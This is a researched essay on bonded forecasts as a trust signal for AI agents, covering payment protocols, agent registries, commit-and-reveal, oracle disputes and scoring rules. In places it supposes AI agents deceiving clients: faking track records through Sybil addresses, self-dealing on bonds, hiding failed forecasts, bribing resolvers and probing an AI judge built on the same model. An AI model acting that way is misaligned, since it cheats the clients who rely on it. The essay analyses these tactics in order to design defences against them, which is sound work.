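# Staked predictions as a trust signal for AI agents

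## What a bonded forecast is and why it might earn trust

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts for someone and can hold or pay money through an address. An address is an account number on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The agent's controller is the person, firm or program that runs it and bears its gains and losses. Agents already buy data, sell services and trade with one another, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer where they do so "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight".

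In an open market, agents often deal with strangers. One agent cannot see which model another runs or what instructions its controller gave it, and the controller can change both at any time. A new address costs almost nothing, so a cheat can abandon an address with a bad reputation and return as a newcomer. The relying party is whoever must still decide whether to give an agent work or money. The value at risk is the most that party could lose if the agent betrays it.

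A bonded forecast, or staked prediction, is one way an unfamiliar agent can try to earn trust. The agent publishes a forecast that others can check later and locks up money, called the bond or stake, behind it. If the forecast fails, the agent loses some or all of the bond under rules fixed in advance. This loss is called forfeiture, though blockchain developers call it slashing. The bond is meant to make confident forecasts expensive for agents that don't know the subject. It is harder to say whether this works in a market where some participants set out to deceive.

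### How agents find, rate and pay one another

A program can easily pay a stranger using x402, a protocol named after 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *x402* documentation describes the exchange, which begins when a program asks a server for something. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and an address to pay. The program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, either alone or through an outside service called a facilitator, then settles it on the blockchain and delivers what the program requested. The payer needs only a crypto wallet, not an account, password or name. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started the protocol and gave it to a new foundation, which by July 2026 had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google (Linux Foundation, 2026).

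None of this helps the payer judge whether the stranger will do good work. To address this problem, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes three public registries, each run by a program on the blockchain.

The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The file doesn't have to name whoever controls the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a much fuller identity that ties together an operator, a software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The owner can also sell the token, and Singh (2026) points out in *What is ERC-8004?* that the agent's reputation goes to the buyer with it.

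The Reputation Registry holds ratings of agents, which the contract accepts from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. A rating is a number with up to two tags identifying what it measures and an optional link to a longer review. The review can include an x402 receipt to show that the reviewer paid for something. The registry computes no official score, so readers must decide whose ratings to count.

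The Validation Registry would let an agent ask an independent checker to confirm a piece of work. Its developers withdrew it to rework it, and the official deployment did not include it, according to Singh's September 2026 account.

The first two registries have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three chains had a valid description file listing at least one service. By the start of December, the *rating changes* page of ASPERN, a site that tracks these markets, showed about 2.36 million registrations, again a count of entries rather than working agents.

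De Rossi and colleagues wanted the evidence to get stronger as the value at risk grows, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Managing someone's savings surely belongs in the upper half of that range. For that task, the official registries currently offer a self-written description and a set of ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found that anyone can fake the ratings for a few cents each. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that the standard can tie a description to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

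### An agent that wants to manage $10,000

Suppose a client has $10,000 and an unknown agent offers to manage it. To win the client over, the agent publishes forecasts, each backed by a $1,000 bond. One gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting.

A bonded forecast needs a bond-taker, a party who takes the other side and collects if the forecast fails. Here the bond-taker thinks 80% is too high and puts up $250 against the agent's $1,000. If the cut comes, the agent gets its bond back plus the $250; otherwise, the bond-taker gets the $1,000. A resolver (a person, a vote or a program) declares what happened, which settles the bond. The forecast, the bond and the outcome then go on the address's track record, the public list of all its forecasts and their outcomes.

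The amounts are not arbitrary. Write *B* for the bond, *W* for the bond-taker's money and *q* for the real probability that the forecast comes true. On average the agent gains

$$qW - (1-q)B$$

per forecast, which is zero when *q* = *B*/(*B* + *W*), in this case 1,000/1,250, or 80%. An agent good enough to pick events that really happen 90% of the time earns $125 a forecast on these terms. One that copies the confident tone, but whose events happen only 60% of the time, loses $250 a forecast. Most of the appeal of bonded forecasts lies in that gap. The calculation assumes, though, that the bond-taker is somebody else. It also leaves out the $10,000: an agent that meant to run off with the client's money could lose nine bonds outright and still come out ahead.

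### What else the agent could offer

The agent can also seek trust in other ways. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the mechanisms that agent protocols use to establish trust into six kinds, four of which are easy to confuse with a bonded forecast or its effects.

The easiest trust signal to produce is a bare claim. An agent's profile might say that it beats the market, and that sentence takes the same effort to write whether or not it is true. Hu and Rong add a problem specific to language models, which can overstate their competence without any intent to deceive.

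A client who relies on customer ratings has to trust the raters as well as the agent. A bonded forecast is instead judged against what happens. The client still depends on whoever reports the event, but far more people can check whether a central bank cut its rate than whether a reviewer was really satisfied, or was really a customer.

Cryptography or special hardware can prove that an agent ran a particular program on particular inputs exactly as it described. Hu and Rong write that such proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment". A client could have perfect proof that the agent ran its published investment model and still lose everything because the model was bad. A forecasting record can help show how good the agent's judgment is, which a proof of execution can't do.

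The closest relative is a deposit against bad work. In the scheme of *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), an agent that has done a task publishes the result with its evidence and leaves a stake in place for a fixed period. Anyone may challenge the result during that time by posting a bond and showing what is wrong, and if no valid challenge arrives the agent gets its stake back. The deposit hangs on the very job that the client cares about. A bonded forecast hangs on an outside event, which is usually easier to settle but tells the client less directly what it wants to know. An honest agent that says 80% and means it will forfeit one bond in five, having done nothing wrong, and a dishonest one can rob the client without forfeiting any. (Hu and Rong also mention prediction markets on an agent's own performance, which fall somewhere in between, since there the event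 in question is whether the agent does its job.)

### Where the idea comes from

Economists first debated staked predictions for humans. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academic institutions reward being popular over being right, and proposed a betting market in which scientists would more formally "stake their reputation" on open questions. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), summarized the position he shared with Robin Hanson and Alex Tabarrok as the view that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. The best-known slogan is the title of Tabarrok's (2012) *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, which defended the idea that the election forecaster Nate Silver should bet on his forecasts. Tabarrok also proposed that a blind trust hold part of Silver's salary, bet it on a randomly chosen side, and tell him which side only after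 the election, so that he could not profit from shading the numbers.

Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, objected to a duty to bet. In a passage that Caplan quoted at Econlib (2009), he wrote that it would be a "tax upon ideas" and that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Another objection matters more for agents. The economist Noah Smith once arranged his bets so that he could not lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok granted the point but thought the case unusual, because most bets are too specific to offset in another market. That seems right for two bloggers who know each other, but an agent in an open market can more easily offset its bet by taking the other side from a second address.

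The first proposals to apply the idea to AI agents were informal. MolTrust, a company that verifies agents' identities, suggested that agents commit to sports predictions before the match, arguing that a made-up claim of 92% accuracy can attract money from dozens of other agents. In *Skin in the Game for AI*, the developer HYPHANTA described having agents bet tokens on their own predictions. After the research agent was wrong three times, the finance agent trusted it less. One person controlled all of these agents, so nobody stood to gain by making one cheat the others.

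*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a more developed system. Agents submit probabilities for questions taken from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and the organisers publish the results in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry. The system shows that a public registry can hold an agent's forecasting record next to its ratings. However, it doesn't test bonds, because the agents put up no money, and the scores in the paper come from a simulation.

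### The argument as seven conditions

A trust signal is something observable that reliable agents show more often than unreliable ones, even when the unreliable ones try to imitate it. How much more often is what counts. Let *S* be the record that the client sees, *R* the case that the agent is reliable and *U* the case that it is not. Bayes' rule gives the client's new odds:

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(U \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid U)}$$

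Invented figures can illustrate how strong a record the client should require. Suppose one in five unknown agents that offer to manage money is reliable, so the odds start at 1 to 4. A reliable agent would earn the client $500, and an unreliable one would take the client's whole $10,000. The client should then hire an agent only if the odds that it is reliable are better than 20 to 1, so the record must be more than 80 times as common among reliable agents as among unreliable ones. If half of the reliable agents can produce such a record, fewer than one in 160 unreliable agents may be able to do so. Starting the agent on $500 instead of $10,000 would reduce the possible loss, but the client would still need odds better than 20 to 1, because at the same rate of return the possible gain would fall to $25.

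Bonded forecasts can reach a bar like that only if the following seven things are true.

1. **The forecast is fixed in advance and judged on a fact the forecaster does not control.** An agent that can reword its forecast afterwards wins without knowing anything. So does one that forecasts the price of a thinly traded token and then buys enough of it to move the price.

2. **The payment rule rewards stating one's real probability.** A payment formula under which a forecaster expects the most by stating its real probability is called a proper scoring rule. The simple bet on the central bank is cruder. An agent that believes 95% and one that believes 81% would both accept it, and the client could not tell them apart.

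3. **Bonds cost unreliable agents more than reliable ones.** The $250 average loss does this in the example, provided that it adds up to more than the imitator hopes to get out of the client.

4. **The record is long enough to show skill.** Caplan concedes in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that a single bet shows little, and rests his case on having won 14 out of 14. At even odds luck would produce that run about once in 16,000 tries. An agent that only ever forecasts things that happen nine times in ten would manage it 23% of the time.

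5. **Losses and records cannot be shed or multiplied across addresses.** Several addresses that look independent but have one controller are Sybil addresses. With a hundred of them a controller can post a hundred different sets of forecasts, abandon the failures and introduce the client to the winner.

6. **Bond-takers are independent of the forecaster and of each other.** Taking the other side of one's own bond, through another address or a confederate, is self-dealing. The $1,000 then moves from one of the controller's pockets to another, and the public record shows a bold forecast with real money behind it. Bond-takers who coordinate among themselves can do a different kind of damage, for instance by agreeing not to compete with one another over the terms.

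7. **Accuracy says something about the conduct the relying party cares about.** The client in the example has no use for interest-rate forecasts as such. It wants to know whether its $10,000 will come back, and an excellent forecaster may also be a thief.

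## What makes a prediction verifiable

A client can learn from an agent's track record only if it accurately shows what the agent forecast and what happened. This requires that the agent made each forecast before anyone could know the outcome, that nobody has removed a forecast since, and that the resolver judged every outcome correctly. Cryptography is almost enough to guarantee the timing. Keeping failed forecasts on the record also requires a financial penalty, and correct judgment depends on people whenever a data feed can't answer the question.

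A prediction should be made before anyone could know the outcome, which may be earlier than the announcement. If a central bank's committee votes in the morning and publishes its decision at 2 p.m., a forecast made at noon could come from a leak, so the deadline should fall before the committee meets.

### Committing to a hidden forecast

In the $1,000 example, the timing is easy to prove. The bond-taker has to see the agent's 80% forecast before betting against it, so the terms are posted publicly on the blockchain, which timestamps them. But when many agents answer the same question, as in Foresight Arena, an agent that knows nothing can wait and copy the others' public forecasts. A 2015 post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog described the same problem in voting, where everybody votes at the last moment because everybody gains by seeing the other answers first.

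The usual solution is commit-and-reveal, which fixes a forecast publicly while keeping it secret. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but in practice nobody can work back from the string to the text or find a second text that produces it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent writes down its address, the question, its forecast and a long random number, the secret.
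2. Before the deadline, it publishes the hash of all this and locks up its bond.
3. After the deadline, it publishes the forecast and the secret.
4. Anyone can hash what the agent published and compare the result with the earlier string. If the agent has changed 80% to 81%, the two won't match.

Without the secret, a rival could uncover a forecast by hashing every possible answer and looking for a match, since there are only 101 answers if agents use whole percentages. Including the address in the hash stops a rival from copying another agent's hash and then copying its reveal.

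### What the hash leaves open

An agent can keep quiet about a forecast that turned out wrong. Suppose a prize pool pays $250 for each correct hidden forecast, since no bond-taker can see the terms. The rules take $1,000 from an agent that reveals a failure but only $100 from one that reveals nothing. The imitator whose events happen 60% of the time would then reveal only its successes. Instead of losing $250 a forecast, it would make

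$$0.6 \times 250 - 0.4 \times 100 = 110$$

dollars, and every forecast it revealed would be correct. Silence therefore has to cost the whole bond, and the track record has to list the unrevealed commitment as a failure. This is hard on an honest agent whose server crashes at the wrong moment. Where the question allows it, the reveal deadline can also fall before the event, so that the agent must speak up before it knows whether it was right.

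The agent can also show its forecast to chosen friends early and prove that it matches the commitment by giving them the text and the secret so they can check the hash. Letting agents replace their commitments until the deadline does little to weaken this proof, because an agent can lock up money that it loses if it changes its commitment.

The Ethereum Foundation post proposed a bet that makes it risky for participants to tell anyone their answers early. Between the commit and the reveal, anyone may bet on what a particular participant has committed to. Suppose someone bets that the target answered "cut". Let *P* be the share of all participants who answered "cut", and *N* the size of the bet. If the target answered "cut", the target pays the bettor *N*(1 − *P*); otherwise the bettor pays the target *NP*. With *P* at 70% and *N* at $100, the bettor wins $30 or loses $70. Someone who knows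 only how participants are leaning overall breaks even on average, while a friend who has seen the target's answer wins every time and can bet anonymously. The proposal was for people who vote on outcomes, but it would work the same way for forecasters. The post acknowledges a drawback, which is that anyone can threaten to force someone else into a gamble, so the bets need a cap. The scheme also can't deter a controller from sharing a forecast among its own addresses, since the controller wouldn't bet against itself.

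Vague wording is harder to fix, because a hash preserves a forecast's words but doesn't clarify their meaning. For example, a forecast of a rate cut "at the next meeting" leaves unclear whether an emergency cut between meetings would count. In June 2026, a Polymarket contract with $345 million in it stalled because it required a "permanent" end to hostilities, while the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Sometimes the outcome doesn't fit the answers a question allows. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship had two declared winners, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's framework could mark only one of them as true.

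*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming the data source, the cut-off time and the treatment of edge cases before anyone bets. On Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, whoever writes a question loses a validity bond if the resolvers declare the question invalid, and the bond grows when invalid questions become more common (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, *Augur*, 2018). An agent that writes its own questions should face a similar rule. Otherwise it gains from vague wording, because it can argue for whichever reading makes its prediction correct.

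Making a question more precise can change its meaning. One Polymarket contract covers activity in Satoshi Nakamoto's bitcoin wallets, and its rules rely on the company Arkham to identify those wallets. This is clearer than asking whether bitcoin's inventor has moved his coins, but the answer depends on Arkham's labels. Challengers still disputed two proposed "Yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

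### Settling what no program can read

A program can settle a forecast about the price of bitcoin from a data feed, but it can't simply look up whether a peace is permanent. On some markets, such as Kalshi, the company decides the outcome. Polymarket uses UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an answer or object to one.

The proposer posts a bond, typically $750. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports an objection window of two hours to two days, after which an unchallenged answer stands. An objector has to match the bond, and the question then goes to people who have staked UMA's token. They vote by commit-and-reveal, with 24 hours to commit votes and another 24 to reveal them, and votes are weighted by stake. According to UMA's documentation, a successful objector receives part of the proposer's bond. Voters lose some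 of their stake for voting wrong or not voting, a penalty introduced in UMA's *DVM 2.0*.

Objections are rare. *Design and Evaluation* reports objections to about 1.5% of proposals, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. Most objections also seem to involve no dishonesty. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

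A low dispute rate is reassuring only if someone is checking the outcomes. Thousands of traders have a reason to check a $345 million market, but the bond-taker may be the only person who cares about a $1,250 bet, and could easily miss a two-hour dispute window. An agent's forecasts therefore need a longer window than a popular market does.

Augur makes each objection more expensive than the last. A reporter chosen in advance stakes tokens on an answer, and anyone can overturn it during a seven-day round by staking enough on a different one. If *A* is the total stake on all answers so far and *S* is the part already on the new answer, the bond required is

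$$B = 2A - 3S.$$

Suppose the central bank did cut its rate, but a dishonest reporter stakes 100 tokens on "no cut". The dispute could run like this:

| Round | Who pays | Bond | Total on "cut" | Total on "no cut" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Report | Dishonest reporter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Honest objectors | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | Dishonest side | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | Honest objectors | 600 | 800 | 400 |

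If the dishonest side gives up here, "cut" becomes final. The honest side gets back its 800 tokens plus the 400 staked against it, a return of 50%. The formula guarantees that return because, after a successful objection, the new answer has *S* + *B* = 2(*A* − *S*) tokens staked on it, twice the stake on everything else.

If nobody gives up, the bonds keep doubling. Once one exceeds 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer, and token holders must choose between them. With 11 million tokens in existence, the example would reach that point in round 12. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to abandon any version that records a false answer, which would make its tokens worthless. With twelve weekly rounds and a split lasting up to 60 days, a client who wants to see a track record could wait nearly five months.

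UMA is faster because it allows only one objection to each proposal before the vote, but the result then depends much more on the voters. *Design and Evaluation* suggests letting language models judge first and leaving ambiguous cases to people. This could create a new loophole, since an AI forecaster running the same model as the judge could test beforehand which readings of a question the judge will accept.

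### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, UMA's voters gave the wrong answer for a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. The market had about $7 million in trades. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Someone had proposed "Yes" too early, someone else had challenged it, and the voters upheld "Yes".

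Suspicion fell on a voter called BornTooLate.eth. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reported that this voter held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and used them to vote "Yes". The biggest winner in the market made about $55,000, and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. Polymarket refused to give refunds.

It is less clear whether anyone planned this for profit. The winnings were modest, and "Yes" needed 65% of the vote, more than any one of the top five holders was likely to have. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, describes how this could happen without a conspiracy. Voters earn more by agreeing with the majority, so if a large holder openly backs the wrong answer early, others may follow to protect their stake. At the time of the survey, five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and thirteen held more than 65%.

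How much stake would make it unprofitable to buy a result? Liu and colleagues answer with a simple bound. An attacker needs 65% of the voting stake, so the total stake behind a vote should be at least

$$\frac{\text{gain from a false result}}{0.65}.$$

A false result worth $6.5 million would require $10 million in stake. Among 3,029 challenged markets, the paper found 24 where all the stake available to vote was worth less than the bound requires. Even where there is enough stake, the bound holds only if liars forfeit theirs. In UMA, the winning vote defines the truth, so a dishonest majority keeps its tokens and the honest minority pays the penalty.

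Liu and colleagues base their estimate of the gain from a false result on the money at stake in the market, which omits the value to an agent of a better track record. A false result on the $1,000 forecast shifts $1,250 between the two sides, but it may also help the agent obtain a client's $10,000, and then another client's. These sums are too small to justify buying UMA's vote, but they could easily justify bribing two members of a panel of three.

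UMA still settles disputes by token vote, despite the criticism. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, audited a managed version of UMA's system that August. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* covers a later design in which only an approved resolver can settle an unchallenged answer, but disputes still go to the token holders. According to Dina, nine holders controlled half of the voting power by the time of the Iran dispute. A month later, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling markets is open to manipulation.

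Liu and colleagues propose that a higher authority review a vote when someone posts a bond to appeal it. The authority would leave the result in place but take the stake of those who voted falsely and compensate the people they harmed. In their simulation, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough honest voters in 99% of the markets with enough stake available. But the guarantee assumes that someone appeals every false result and that the authority judges correctly, so users would still have to trust the authority.

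### Forecasters who can cause the event

Even a perfect resolver can't correct for a forecaster who made the event happen. A referee can bet on a match, and a software engineer can bet that a release will be late and then delay it. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* models this problem with two traders, Alice and Bob, whose votes also decide the outcome. Each receives a private hint about the truth. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. The market pays according to the average vote, and Bob votes honestly if he has not traded.

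Once Alice has pushed the price down, she does best by voting low, regardless of her hint. How useful the price is as a forecast then depends on whether Bob is likely to trade. If he is, Alice moves the price only part of the way, for example from 50% to 20%, leaving enough profit for Bob to gain by voting with her. Under one common payment rule, she takes 68% of the profit and he takes 32%, and the outcome may be unrelated to the truth. If Bob is likely to stay out, Alice has to predict his honest vote, so her trade reveals real information.

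Honest outsiders can thus protect a forecast, but in the model they do so only under strict conditions. In the cases that Chakraborty and Das plotted, Bob had to stay out of the market with a probability of at least 80%, and often more than 95%. That would be hard to guarantee in an open market of anonymous agents.

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, looked for rules that would keep the people who vote on an outcome honest even when they have bet on it. Their market pays out in proportion to the votes. With 25 voters, one liar could move only $50 of a $1,250 pot, but could move all of it in a close majority vote. Voters are paid from trading fees for matching another randomly chosen voter, under a formula designed to make honest voting their best strategy. Choosing the voters after betting closes makes it harder to target a particular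 market. These rules work best when honest voters expect to agree, as they would about who won a basketball final, and much less well when the question is whether a politician lied in a debate.

These rules protect the vote, while protecting the event itself comes down to choosing the right questions. Let *K* be the cost of changing the outcome and *V* the most that a better record could bring the agent from its clients. By turning a failure into a success, the agent keeps its bond *B* and wins the bond-taker's *W*, so a question is safe from the agent only if

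$$K > B + W + V.$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is at most $11,250. The bond-taker can also sabotage a forecast and gain up to $1,250 by doing so.

A major central bank's decision or a national election easily passes this test, as long as the agent has no inside influence over it. The price of a thinly traded token fails, as does the question of whether a small website will go offline, because an agent could influence either outcome. Prices at a single moment are especially suspect. Liu and colleagues cite research by Dai and others on traders who move a price just before a market settles on it. A weekly average would be more expensive to distort. Forecasts about the agent's own work also fail, because the agent is supposed to influence the outcome. A promise to deliver by Friday may be worth backing with a bond, but keeping it isn't evidence of the agent's foresight.

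### Whether a bond needs a dispute procedure

Developers discussing ERC-8004 on Ethereum's forum disagreed about how much verification a bond needs. One contributor wanted the standard to include lightweight bonds, with which an agent would lock up tokens to vouch for another agent. The contributor argued that nothing deters spammers, low-quality agents and Sybil addresses when claims are free. Another developer replied that a light bond with no way to verify or dispute a claim isn't secure enough for most applications, and that a single built-in bond rule would suit too few kinds of agent. The standard lets users choose their own trust mechanism.

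The reply is more convincing on security. A bond that nobody can claim costs its owner only the interest. At 5% a year, displaying $1,000 for a month costs about $4. The case for light bonds is stronger for spam, since a thousand addresses would tie up $1 million and cost about $4,200 a month. That would discourage someone who expects to make a dollar from each address, but not someone who hopes to steal $10,000 with one.

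Several developers have since offered bonds with a dispute procedure. In AgentBond, described in posts on Ethereum's forum, an agent loses its bond to its client if two of three reviewers find that it failed. AgentChain lets a challenger narrow a disagreement about a computation to a single step, which a program can then check. This takes 11 rounds for four billion steps and needs no human judge, but it can't establish facts outside the computation, such as whether a central bank cut its rate.

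A forecast about a central bank can be resolved by a simpler method, because the outcome is public and the bond-taker has $1,000 at stake in a correct result. The bond-taker still needs a way to object to the result, and bribing the resolver must cost either side at least as much as it would gain from a false result.

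## Payment rules that reward stating one's real probability

Suppose the agent and the bond-taker each put up $1,000 on whether the central bank will cut its rate, and the winner takes it all. Let *q* be the probability that the agent really gives to a cut. On average, betting on the cut earns the agent

$$1{,}000q - 1{,}000(1-q) = 1{,}000(2q-1)$$

dollars, which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. An agent at 51% and an agent at 99% therefore make the same bet, and a client learns only which side each of them favours. Letting them choose the stake may not help. Expected profit grows in proportion to the stake, so an agent that cares only about its average profit should stake as much as it can at 51%, exactly as it should at 99%.

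Uneven odds, as in the earlier bet of $1,000 against $250, only change the probability at which the bet becomes worth taking. A client could offer a series of bets at different odds and note where the agent stops accepting, but each bet would need a bond-taker.

Paying an agent in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome encourages it to exaggerate. Suppose the agent states a probability *r* that the cut will come, and receives $1,000 × *r* if it does and $1,000 × (1 − *r*) if it doesn't. If the agent's real probability is *q*, its average payment is 1,000[(1 − *q*) + *r*(2*q* − 1)] dollars. When *q* is above one half, this average rises with *r*, so the agent earns the most by claiming to be certain that the cut will come.

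### The Brier score

The most common proper scoring rule goes back to a 1950 paper by G. W. Brier on checking weather forecasts. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error,

$$(r-x)^2,$$

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Two lines show that honesty gives the lowest expected score:

$$\begin{aligned}
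E[(r-x)^2] &= q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2\\
&= (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The agent can't change the last term, which measures how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when the agent states its real probability and positive otherwise.

The score becomes a bond if the agent forfeits that fraction of $1,000. An agent that believes the probability is 60% then expects to lose $240 if it says 60%, $280 if it says 80% and $400 if it says 100%. Nobody would post a bond on these terms unpaid, but a sponsor can add a flat fee without changing the incentive to state one's real probability.

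The payment rule gives an agent little reason to avoid small misstatements, because the average penalty grows with the square of the gap between its stated and real probabilities. This agent loses $2.50 on average if it says 65% when it believes 60%, which it can easily afford if bold forecasts attract clients.

A proper rule also can't make the agent's belief accurate, so an overconfident agent can honestly state 90% for predictions that come true far less often. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on Kalshi questions and found all of them overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 12 to 40 percentage points.

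### A betting pool that needs no sponsor

In an open market there may be no sponsor to pay the fee. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, showed how forecasters can fund one another's rewards. Each forecaster *i* puts a wager *m<sub>i</sub>* into a common pot and states a probability *r<sub>i</sub>*. Its score is *s<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *x*)², the Brier score turned upside down so that higher is better. After the event, it receives

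$$\Pi_i = m_i\left(1 + s_i - \frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right).$$

The 1 in the brackets returns the wager, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the forecaster's score for accuracy. The fraction is the average score in the pot, weighted by wager. A forecaster therefore profits if its score is above that average and loses money if it is below. Multiplying by *m<sub>i</sub>* makes the profit or loss proportional to the forecaster's wager.

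A forecaster's own score is part of the average that it has to beat. If it owns half the pot and improves its score by 0.1, the average rises by 0.05, so it keeps half of the benefit. Honesty still pays best, though less strongly than for a small player. Lambert and colleagues proved that the scheme, which they call a weighted-score mechanism, has seven properties:

- **Budget balance:** the pot pays out exactly what went in.
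- **Anonymity:** payouts depend on the wagers and forecasts, whoever made them.
- **Truthfulness:** a forecaster expects the most from stating its real probability, whatever the others say.
- **Normality:** if a forecaster changes its report and expects to gain, nobody else can expect to gain from the change.
- **Sybilproofness:** splitting a wager among several accounts with the same forecast changes nothing.
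- **Individual rationality:** by its own reckoning, an honest forecaster never expects a loss.
- **Monotonicity:** a larger wager increases an expected profit, and it also increases an expected loss.

They also proved that, among rules with smooth payouts, only this family has the first five properties together. A designer can change the payouts by adjusting the score function, but any other change means giving up one of the five. Even with these properties, forecasters who disagree can agree to submit the same report and guarantee themselves a joint gain.

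### How little of a wager may be at risk

Suppose three forecasters wager $100, $50 and $50 on the same event and state probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the event happens, their scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51. The average score, weighted by wager, is 0.8175. The first forecaster beats it by 0.1425 and so gains $14.25 on its $100.

| Wager | Forecast | Net result if the event happens | Net result if it doesn't |
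|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 0.8 | +$14.25 | −$20.75 |
| $50 | 0.6 | +$1.13 | +$3.63 |
| $50 | 0.3 | −$15.38 | +$17.13 |

A public record would show that the first forecaster wagered $100, but against these rivals the forecaster could lose at most $20.75. Even if both rivals had forecast perfectly, it would have lost only $32. Lambert and colleagues point out that anyone who states a probability other than 0 or 1 is certain to get part of the wager back.

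The second forecaster comes out ahead either way because its forecast is close to the pool's average, and squared-error scoring favours forecasts near the middle. A copycat that can see the other two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.3, can exploit this by reporting their average, which is about 0.63 with the larger wager counted double. Its $50 then earns $2.08 whatever happens. The pool therefore needs to hide forecasts, as the commit-and-reveal procedure does. Otherwise, a wager may put no money at risk.

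AI forecasters may also agree so closely that little money changes hands. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of them. Had they played one another in a weighted-score pool at $1,000 a match, each would have shown $104,000 in wagers, yet the most accurate would have finished only about $640 ahead of the least accurate. (This halves their Brier scores, which cover three outcomes and run from 0 to 2.)

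Lambert and colleagues describe a way to increase how much a forecaster can lose. After the forecasts are in, a coin toss decides between the usual score and a cruder one, which gives 1 to everybody on the right side of 50% and 0 to everybody else. Stating one's real probability is still the best strategy, since the usual score applies half the time. In the example, the crude score raises the first forecaster's possible loss from $20.75 to $25. The loss approaches the full wager only when that wager is a small part of the pot and nearly everybody else is right.

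A forecaster's profit is also capped at the amount it wagered, so the pool can't offer the large payouts that ordinary bets give for correct long shots. Dividing the whole pool in proportion to wager times score removes the cap, but then stating one's real probability is only approximately the best strategy, and only in large pools.

In the simple bet with the bond-taker, the agent risks its whole $1,000 but reveals less about its probability than it would in a pool. A track record that mixes the two kinds of forecast should list the largest possible loss beside each wager, since the total wagered would overstate how much agents in pools had risked.

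### When honest reporting stops being the best policy

Lambert and colleagues assume that forecasters care only about their average profit, which they consider reasonable when little money is at stake. But a bond meant to impress a client has to be larger, and a cautious controller will then shift its forecasts towards 50%, where the payout depends less on luck.

Suppose a controller values each doubling of its wealth equally and stakes its entire $1,000 on a Brier-scored forecast. If it believes the event is 90% likely, its best report is about 78%. If it had $10,000 and staked the same $1,000, it would report 89%. A client comparing the two forecasts might think the richer agent knew more, even though both forecasts reflect the same 90% belief.

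A random draw can remove this distortion. The controller loses the whole bond with a probability equal to the Brier score, rather than losing that fraction of it. Since the controller either keeps the whole bond or loses it, even a cautious controller wants the best chance of keeping it, and gets that chance by stating the real probability. The draw must come from a source that neither side can influence.

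Small budgets also give agents little reason to become well informed. If an agent with $50 knows the exact probability and everybody else is off by ten points, it gains at most 50 cents on average. Researching the question could easily cost more than that. Lambert and colleagues note that in ordinary prediction markets, an informed trader may also lack the money to move the price as far as its belief would justify.

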